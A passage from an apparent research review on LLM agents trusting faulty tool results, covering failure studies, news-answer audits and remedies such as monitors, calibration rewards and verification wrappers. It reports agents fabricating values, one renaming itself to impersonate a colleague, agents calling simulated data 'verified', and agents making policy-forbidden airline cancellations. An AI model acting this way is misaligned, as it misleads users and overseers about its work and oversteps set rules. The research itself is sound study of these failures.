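Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of each error, including errors that came from tools. They took 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require research, and traced each failure back to the earliest fault that led to it:

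| Where the failure began | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| An invented fact, result or input | 25 |
| A tool result or other observation that an agent misread or dropped | 10 |
| A faulty hand-off between agents | 8 |
| A fault in the interface to a tool | 7 |
| A defective task description | 4 |
| A fault in an external system | 1 |

Only eight of the 95 failures began with a tool interface or an external system. This may be an undercount, since a false web page looks like a true one unless something else in the run contradicts it. Even if the real number were much higher, the agents' own decisions and fabrications would still be the main cause of failure in this sample.

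A failure can involve both an agent's invention and a bad tool result. In some runs, an agent passed a made-up value to a tool, such as a placeholder file path, and the tool reported success. The agent made the original error, but the tool's reply made the value look valid.

An agent can also create the misleading data itself. In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. The chat service had carried out every request, and two observations during the run should have alerted the agent to the problem.

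In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the agents received evidence against the error before the failure. They never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in only seven. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. This resembles the arithmetic runs in which Qwen worked out the right answer and then reported the interpreter's wrong one.

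However, the sample contains only failures. If an agent reads the contrary evidence and corrects itself, its run will often succeed and so be left out. The figures show that failing agents usually had a chance to do better, but we can't use them to estimate how often agents in general ignore such evidence.

The annotation is another weakness, because Claude read and annotated each run only once, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. They do offer a partial comparison for 88 runs in which people had previously marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the marked step in 52 of these runs. In 37 runs it placed the origin earlier, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

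A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, covered 58 runs by one of the systems. It showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People had blamed another agent for 21 of those 25 failures, usually the web-browsing agent. So even a careful reader of these records can mistake a software fault for an agent's error.

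### Actions that succeed when they shouldn't

A tool can correctly report that an action succeeded even when the agent should not have taken it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this in simulated airline customer service. The agent had to follow the airline's written policy, but its tools didn't enforce that policy. They would cancel a booking at the agent's request even if the policy prohibited the cancellation.

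An agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed the task in 74 of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the airline's database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error. An operator watching only for error messages would have missed these failures, which made up about 137 runs, or 55% of the total.

The tool's result was true in these cases, because the booking really was cancelled. The agent over-relied on the tool only if it took "cancelled" to mean that the cancellation was allowed, and the final database can't show whether the agent read it that way. The 78% could also include runs in which the agent failed to make a required change. It measures how often failures go unannounced, which is a much broader category than misplaced trust.

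This figure depends heavily on tool design. In the retail tests in the same family, the tools check the rules themselves, so a forbidden cancellation changes nothing and returns an error. The airline tools would make the same forbidden change without returning an error. The figure also depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. In the same set-up, GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of the runs, though Reddy and colleagues report that it still attempted some forbidden changes.

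### Bug reports

Public bug reports confirm that working software returns misleading results to agents. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected reports from GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss faults, to justify 22 kinds of test for models that use tools. Many of the reports concern loud failures or programs that hang, but several describe silent ones:

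- A tool for querying NetBox, a database of network equipment, had a filter with a misleading description. Instead of the records that matched, it returned all of them.
- A flight search in an agent benchmark claimed to find direct flights but really looked for flights with one stop.
- Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, produced malformed output, and a tool call disappeared without any error.

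The developer magicboxlab-ai describes the opposite problem with NetBox, in which filtering certain records by site silently left out any that belonged to a location within the site. An agent asked to count the records at one site could give a total that was too high because of the first fault or too low because of this one, and either total could look normal. Both faults are real-world examples of the partial and unfiltered data that misled agents in the experiments with failing tools.

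Zhou and colleagues list no reports of out-of-date data. Their list also can't show how common any fault is, because they picked reports to match their tests. When they reread the reports, they replaced two that described different problems, one of them a bug in a benchmark's scoring. For four of the 22 tests, they found no single report that matched exactly. The reports are good evidence that such faults exist, but the summaries rarely record whether an agent passed the result to a user.

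### News answers from deployed assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test of deployed products. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study covered 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

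EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 35%.

Most of the problems in the 45% concern sources. An assistant can report a page accurately but cite the wrong publisher, or none, so the 45% is not a rate of over-reliance on search results. The 20% is a closer measure, but it combines outdated information with details that the assistants invented.

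Individual examples show how hard it is to tell misplaced trust in a source from an assistant's own error. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report on the study, describes how Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it missed the vote of May 2025. Its search may have returned an old page, or it may have relied on what the model had learned in training, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The same report mentions nonexistent links and false quotations, which the assistants probably invented. According to the security association ASIS, some answers also presented satire or opinion as fact. These are the most likely cases of misplaced trust in a real source, since the text existed and the assistant misjudged what kind of text it was.

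Sourcing errors can make any of these mistakes more persuasive. The EBU and BBC were particularly concerned about answers that attributed incorrect claims to publishers that hadn't made them. A reader who trusts the publisher may believe the claim.

The assistants seem to have improved somewhat during 2025. ASIS reports that 51% of answers had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, compared with 37% in the later comparison. But a Polish repetition of the study, presented in January 2026, had similar results (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026). The EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures in July 2026, by which time 10% of respondents to an annual survey used chatbots for news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The companies have released newer models since the tests,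 so the rates may be out of date.

The journalists asked their questions to grade the answers, so the audit doesn't include people who acted on a wrong one. It shows that misleading answers were common in these products, but it can't measure the harm they caused.

### Errors that nobody notices

These failures were recorded only because someone knew or discovered the right answer. Benchmark designers have answer keys, and the journalists knew the news in their own countries. Ordinary users often ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, and they may not look any further. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The others have little reason to check an answer that sounds confident. In the chair example, the shop manager could lose a customer over the inflated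 quote and never connect the loss with an exchange rate.

Public reports probably make silent failures look rarer than they are. If users reported one in ten loud failures but only one in a thousand silent ones, a list of 90 loud and 10 silent failures would represent 900 loud and 10,000 silent ones. These numbers are invented, but a list will underrepresent silent failures whenever people notice them much less often than loud ones.

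Most of these records also can't be used to calculate a base rate, because they don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Bug reports don't include the calls that worked, and Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. The broadcasters assessed good answers as well as bad ones, but they chose the questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones people usually ask.

To measure how often real tool errors reach users, a company could check a random sample of tool results from its agents' ordinary work against an independent source, then trace the wrong ones to see which ended up in an answer. *ToolGate* comes closest to this, but its questions came from benchmarks and its annotator's judgments were often inconsistent.

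## Experiments that try to make agents check their tools

Researchers have tried to stop agents from adopting wrong tool results through instructions, reliability labels, extra training, changes to a model's activations, and checks by outside software. An agent that ignored its tools would avoid these errors but lose the benefit of correct results, so judging a remedy requires measuring both how many errors it prevents when a tool is wrong and how much it reduces accuracy when the tool is right. Most of the remedies reduced errors a little, and some reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile.

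### Weighing the two numbers

Suppose a remedy prevents errors in a share $a$ of the cases where the tool is wrong, and causes errors in a share $\ell$ of the cases where it is right. If the tool is wrong with probability $e$, the remedy helps overall when $e \times a$ is larger than $(1-e) \times \ell$, which means

$$e > \frac{\ell}{a+\ell}$$

A remedy that prevents ten errors per hundred wrong results and causes one per hundred correct results reduces total errors only if the tool is wrong more than 9% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, it would cause more errors than it prevents. Most of the experiments corrupt every result, which makes the rate of prevented errors, $a$, easy to see, but in ordinary use even a small rate of caused errors, $\ell$, can matter more.

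### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six of their 14 models. One told the agent to compare tool results with what it already knew, one told it to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and one told it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer. Each cell below gives the accuracy with correct results, then the adoption rate with plausible wrong ones:

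| Tool | No added instruction | Verify | Compare | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code interpreter | 99.8% / 40.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The instruction to verify worked best overall. It made agents adopt fewer wrong results from all three tools, with almost no downside, though they still adopted 70% of the wrong search results. Comparing results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong search results further, but it also led agents to reject some correct ones, as expected, since the models often didn't know the answers themselves.

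Part of the improvement in search comes from counting different questions. The adoption rate covers only runs in which the agent saw the planted answer, and a new instruction can change what the agent searches for and therefore whether it sees that answer. With the instruction to compare, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%. On the questions where it saw the planted answer both with and without the instruction, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. On such questions, the instruction to compare lowered the average adoption rate in search by 5.3 points, and the instruction to verify lowered it by 4.0.

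The instruction to compare lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so by the formula above it is worth using only if search results are wrong more than 38% of the time. That is a low estimate, because an agent that rejects a wrong result may still give a different wrong answer.

The measured loss from the instruction to verify was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.7. If the true loss were 0.9 points, the instruction would help overall only with a search tool that is wrong more than 18% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, even a loss of 0.05 points would cancel the benefit, and 418 questions are too few to detect a loss that small. So the instruction looks harmless, but the experiment doesn't show that it would help with a tool that is usually right.

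The test also made it hard for this instruction to help, because the planted errors persisted and an agent that checked mostly collected more wrong evidence. Checks would probably catch more errors if the agent had an independent source. The fault in the code interpreter was easier to expose than a planted search answer, which may be one reason checking worked better for code.

The effect of each instruction varied widely between models. For code, the instruction to verify lowered adoption by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 7 for GPT-5.4-mini. The instruction to compare lowered it by 7 points for nano and 25 for mini. In search, the instruction to verify lowered adoption by 11 points for GPT-OSS-20B but had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B. A developer can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another, even within the same family.

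Adoption is a poor measure of whether the instruction to disclose conflicts works, because an answer that repeats a wrong value counts as adopting it even if the answer also warns the user. An agent could therefore follow the instruction perfectly and show no improvement. With this instruction, Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of false claims in summaries rose by 11.5 points, perhaps because an agent has to mention a disputed claim to report it.

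### Labels on tool results

As described earlier, telling the six models that a search result had "Low" reliability lowered average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Yang and colleagues also tried the label "High", which gave 74.9%, and labels that named a source. Which source the label named made little difference. Adoption was 72.4% for results labelled Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X.

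Some of these reductions come from the instruction to consider the labels rather than from the labels' content. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of the wrong result fell from 81.4% to 72.5% even when the result was labeled 0.95 reliable. Comparing "High" with "Low" labels removes this effect because the instruction was the same for both. On questions where the agent saw the planted answer under both labels, adoption differed by 4.4 points, so the labels' content had only a small effect.

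The researchers attached these labels only to corrupted results, so the trial doesn't measure how often a "Low" label would make an agent reject a correct result. A search company would also need to know which of its results to label "Low".

### Training models to resist

Instructions leave the model itself unchanged. Yang and colleagues also trained three models on factual questions paired with artificial search results, using four methods:

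- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to imitate successful runs with correct search results.
- **Fine-tuning with recovery** added successful runs in which the agent had resisted a wrong result.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) used pairs of responses to the same wrong result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) let the model make several attempts at each question and rewarded right answers, whether the search results were correct or corrupted.

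The table gives the change in each model's accuracy with correct search results, then the change in its adoption rate with wrong ones, both in percentage points:

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
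| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption of wrong results in all three models, and only its effect on Qwen is clearly larger than chance. Given how much accuracy Qwen lost, DPO would help it only with a search tool that is wrong more than 26% of the time. GRPO barely changed accuracy but slightly raised adoption in two of the three models, though these increases could be due to chance. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy and raised its adoption of wrong results, even when the training examples included agents resisting them.

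The researchers also tried on-policy distillation on Gemma-4-12B. In this method, a model generates its own responses and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. All three trained versions adopted more of the tool's errors and were less accurate when the tool's results were correct.

Training with GRPO may have produced so little resistance because GRPO relies on differences in reward between a model's attempts at the same question. If every attempt copies the wrong search result, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. GRPO can therefore teach resistance only on questions where the model already resists some of the time. Yang and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to training at the scale they tried, so a much larger run might do better.

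### Steering the activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can also change them while the model is writing. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations after corrupted results from the code interpreter and subtracted the average after correct ones. They then added this difference $v$ to the activations $h$, at a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{corrupted}} - \bar{h}_{\text{correct}}$$

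A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the state it is usually in after a corrupted result. With this push, the models generally adopted fewer wrong results on 100 new problems. At a strength of 0.25, Qwen3-30B also gave more right answers when the interpreter was wrong, without becoming less accurate when the interpreter was right. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B adopted fewer wrong numbers, but their accuracy didn't rise to match, so they often replaced one wrong answer with another. At the highest strength, all three models also became less accurate when the interpreter's result was correct.

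This loss makes sense, because steering adds the same push whether the result is right or wrong. It makes the model more likely to distrust any result, but no better at telling right results from wrong ones. The probes discussed earlier separated right from wrong results almost perfectly in this experiment, so a developer could try steering only when a probe flags a result as wrong. That would work only if the probe also detected other kinds of error.

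### Rewarding accurate confidence

If an agent can't avoid a wrong answer, it can at least state low confidence in it. Xuan and colleagues trained small search agents with rewards that depend on both the answer and the stated confidence. The simplest such reward gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared error in the confidence. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence:

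$$R = y - \lambda (q - y)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this reward has a loophole. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 if the agent states zero confidence. An agent that has a 20% chance of being right and honestly states 20% confidence can expect a reward of only 0.04, barely more than it would get by giving up, so it has little reason to try hard questions.

Xuan and colleagues' alternative, the margin-separated reward, always gives at least 1 for a right answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one:

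$$R = y\left[1 + b_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)\right] - (1-y)\,b_2 q^2$$

The positive weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ set how much the confidence matters for right and wrong answers. If the agent's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E(q) = p\left[1 + b_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)\right] - (1-p)\,b_2 q^2$$

To find the confidence that earns the most, set the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero:

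$$2p\,b_1(1-q) - 2(1-p)\,b_2 q = 0$$

$$q^* = \frac{p\,b_1}{p\,b_1 + (1-p)\,b_2}$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, $q^*$ equals $p$ only when $b_1 = b_2$. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.6. The agent does best by stating 60% if the weights are equal, 43% if $b_2$ is twice $b_1$, and 75% if $b_1$ is twice $b_2$. Unequal weights would therefore train an agent to misstate its confidence, although a developer might choose a larger $b_2$ if overconfidence is especially dangerous.

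With equal weights $b$, the agent in the earlier example, which has a 20% chance of being right, can expect 0.2 + 0.04*b*, so even a long shot is worth trying. In this case the margin-separated reward is also just a rescaled version of the simpler one:

$$R = (1+b)\left[y - \frac{b}{1+b}(q-y)^2\right]$$

For example, $b = 0.5$ gives the simple reward with $\lambda = 1/3$, multiplied by 1.5. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. Lowering $\lambda$ below 1 therefore closes the loophole just as well, and Xuan and colleagues tested $\lambda = 1/3$ too. The results below are for 1,000 short factual questions from outside the training set, with accuracy followed by ECE:

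| Model | Rewarded for right answers only | Simple reward, $\lambda = 1$ | Simple reward, $\lambda = 1/3$ | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% / 0.610 | 21.2% / 0.027 | 35.8% / 0.203 | 36.6% / 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% / 0.441 | 24.4% / 0.050 | 40.5% / 0.177 | 40.9% / 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% / 0.287 | 33.1% / 0.036 | 40.1% / 0.127 | 41.8% / 0.106 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the agents became almost perfectly calibrated but lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy, which is consistent with the loophole, though the 7-billion-parameter model gained accuracy on one of the training datasets. The margin-separated reward lowered the ECE by 63% to 68% and barely changed accuracy. It did only slightly better than $\lambda = 1/3$, as expected from two such similar rewards.

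The agents also became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On the same questions, the AUROC of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.702 to 0.763. Lowering every confidence score by temperature scaling, a standard statistical method, left the AUROC unchanged and only reduced the ECE from 0.610 to 0.583, so training did more than lower the agent's confidence.

The reward helped less on hard mathematics with a code interpreter. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on the 2024 AIME problems, which still left the agent badly overconfident. On the easier MATH-500, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

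An agent trained to give calibrated confidence could still wrongly quote $5,814 for the Italian chairs, but if it stated 40% confidence instead of 95%, the shop manager would have a reason to check the exchange rate. Xuan and colleagues found that their agents stayed better calibrated than ordinary agents when they moved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to a commercial web search. Both tools were working, though, so this doesn't show that the agents' confidence would fall if a familiar tool suddenly began returning false results.

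### A second model that watches the agent

Kaynar and colleagues left their four agents unchanged and gave them a monitor, a separate program built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they describe as stronger than any of the agents. Once a tool has returned an error, the monitor reviews the agent's work after every step. It looks for repeated identical calls, several errors in a row, and signs that the agent is inventing data or giving up too early. It can advise the agent up to five times per run, for example to retry after a timeout or to look for another source when a file is locked.

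The monitor also checks the final answer:

1. A program picks out the main values in the answer. If it finds none, it asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task asks for a total, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
3. For other values, the program searches the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of the values appears there.
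4. If the answer is still unresolved, Sonnet checks only whether it addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier monitor used a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so Kaynar and colleagues chose to do most of the checking with ordinary code.

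They also tried a much cheaper remedy, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. These are the results for runs with a tool fault:

| Set-up | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without the check in step 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

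The honesty instruction achieved more than half of the monitor's reduction in fabrication and didn't need a second model, but it didn't help agents find the right answer. It worked best when the agent received an explicit error. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system refused permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the agent received only partial data. An agent that believes it has all the data has no reason to apply the instruction.

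The monitor also raised the share of correct answers, mostly for the weakest agents. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B from 33% to 55%, while DeepSeek-V4 went from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but also gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers, so for that agent the monitor mostly replaced false answers, and some correct ones, with admissions of failure.

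The monitor was a stronger model than the agents, so some of the gain may come from a better model's advice. A monitor built on the same model as the agent would show how much the checking itself contributes. The monitor's step-by-step review also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's 11 steps. The published results cover only runs with a fault, so they show the monitor's benefit but not any loss of accuracy it causes when every tool works.

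### Why a false output passes the check

When tools returned partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs, because a shortened result produces no error to trigger it.

The final check can't fill this gap, because it compares the answer with what the tools returned, not with the truth. In the earlier example where the agent received half of the revenue rows, the program would add up the same rows and also get $32,000. In the chair example, it would find 1.71 in the currency service's output and 5,814 in the interpreter's output, and the multiplication would be correct. Both wrong answers would pass because they follow correctly from faulty tool results.

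Such a check can even penalize an agent for correcting an error. Suppose the agent rejects 1.71, remembers a rate of about 1.17 and works out $3,978 in its reasoning. That figure appears in no tool output, so the check could reject the right answer and lead the agent back to the wrong one. To catch a false output, a check needs information from another source, such as an independent exchange rate or the number of rows the database should contain.

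### Checking an action before repeating it

For tools that change something, the outside information can be the state of the service. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that checks whether an action has already happened before repeating it. After an ambiguous response such as a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and looks up the result. It reports success if the action has happened, resends the request once with the same idempotency key if it hasn't, and looks again if the state is unclear.

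The look-up has to check everything the action was meant to do. When an agent records an invoice, for example, finding a row isn't enough, because the row may lack the amount. Developers have to write these checks by hand for every kind of action.

The researchers compared the wrapper with an agent that they had told to retry without checking, in 25 runs per setting:

| Task | Faults | Duplicates: blind retry | Duplicates: wrapper | Success: blind retry | Success: wrapper |
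|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Rare | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | Moderate | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | Common | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Rare | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Moderate | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record an invoice | Common | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

These gains are measured against a deliberately bad policy, so they probably overstate how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks before it retries. The 100% success rates also need some caution. Activating a customer includes sending exactly one welcome message, but the stated success condition covers only the customer's status and activation time, which may explain how a run could contain a duplicate and still succeed.

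A separate comparison suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Success was about 58% with blind retries, 80% when the wrapper checked but never retried, and 72% when it checked and then retried if necessary. The difference between 80% and 72% could easily be chance, but a retry does create another opportunity for a duplicate. These results all come from one small Gemini model in a simulator. The wrapper also depends on an accurate look-up, so it would have trouble with the delayed actions described earlier.

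### Tools that become harmful later

Other outside checks use a tool's past behaviour. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only in certain later calls. No single result looks suspicious, so inspecting results one at a time doesn't help much. The paper's defence gives a trained language model a summary of the tool's behaviour so far, including any inconsistencies and warnings, along with the details of the agent's next call. The model then classifies that call as high or low risk.

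The best version, built on Mistral-7B, accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones. Yan and colleagues combine these rates into one score:

$$100 - 2 \times (\text{harmful calls accepted, \%}) - 1.5 \times (\text{normal calls rejected, \%})$$

Negative scores count as zero, so a defence that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The best version scored 84.2 on cases like those it was trained on and 56.9 on other kinds. If it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected equally often, a score of 56.9 would mean an error rate of about 12% for each.

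In ordinary use, even the 5% rate of false rejections could be a serious problem. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, the defence would block about 50 normal calls for every harmful one it stopped. Malicious tools are also a different problem from accidental errors. A currency service that swaps two digits once might have had a perfect record until then.

### What remains after a result is rejected

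Even an agent that detects every wrong result needs another source for its answer. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, that source was the model's own memory. The HotpotQA scores given earlier imply that rejecting every persistently wrong result would raise Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most about 18 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by at most about three.

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs while corrupting 30%, 50% or 70% of search results. One was a prompt warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable. The other was a re-query check, which drew two results for each search and accepted them only if they shared enough words. Otherwise the agent received a message that the search had found nothing. These are the changes in F1:

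| Repair | Model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Sceptical prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Re-query check | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Re-query check | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

In Qwen's runs, the re-query check never accepted a corrupted result, but it also rejected many correct ones. It accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results at the three levels of corruption, close to the 49%, 25% and 9% chance that two independent results are both correct. The check therefore seems to have rejected a correct result whenever the other result in the pair was corrupted. At the highest level, 30% of results were correct, and the agent saw fewer than a third of them. Llama could answer almost nothing from memory, so the harm from losing correct results probably outweighed the benefit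 of avoiding corrupted ones.

The check also had an advantage that real checks often lack, because the simulator corrupted the two results independently. If a persistent fault made a tool return the same wrong result twice, the check would accept it.

To test how much the fallback matters within one model, Zhang and colleagues separated questions that Qwen could answer in a plain quiz from those it couldn't. With 70% of results corrupted, the re-query check raised Qwen's success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions it knew and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. The gain on known questions is clear, but the loss on unknown ones could be chance. Across several ways of dividing the questions, the results didn't consistently meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, and they call the evidence directional.

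An agent that rejects a tool's result can consult a second source or tell the user that it couldn't find a reliable answer, instead of falling back on memory. Agents get no credit in the F1 score for admitting this, so these experiments may understate the value of rejecting bad evidence for a user who would rather have no answer than a false one.

### A gate between two tools

When two tools are available, each can be the fallback for the other. Wang and Vemuri tried this with agents that sort scientific papers. They used a gate, a rule outside the agent, to select an answer from one of two agents, one with a neighbour look-up and the other with a graph network. If more than 40% of a paper's neighbours with known categories were in the same category, the gate selected the look-up agent's answer. Otherwise it selected the graph network agent's answer.

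| Neighbours in the paper's own category | Agent with graph network | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Some | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Most | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| All papers | 0.481 | 0.475 |

The gate recovered about half of the possible gain for papers whose neighbours mostly shared their category, but it lost as much on other papers. It checks only whether a paper's neighbours have the same category as one another, and that category may be wrong for the paper itself, as when a biology paper mostly cites statistics papers.

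In one run, the gate seemed to improve overall accuracy by about 0.07, but the gain disappeared when Wang and Vemuri averaged five runs. They also trained a more flexible gate on four signals, including the graph network's stated confidence. It reached 0.496, compared with 0.481 for the agent that nearly always copied the graph network and 0.656 for a chooser with perfect hindsight. Their best estimates of what these signals could achieve also fell far short of 0.656, so a cleverer rule would probably not have helped much without better information about when the graph network was wrong.
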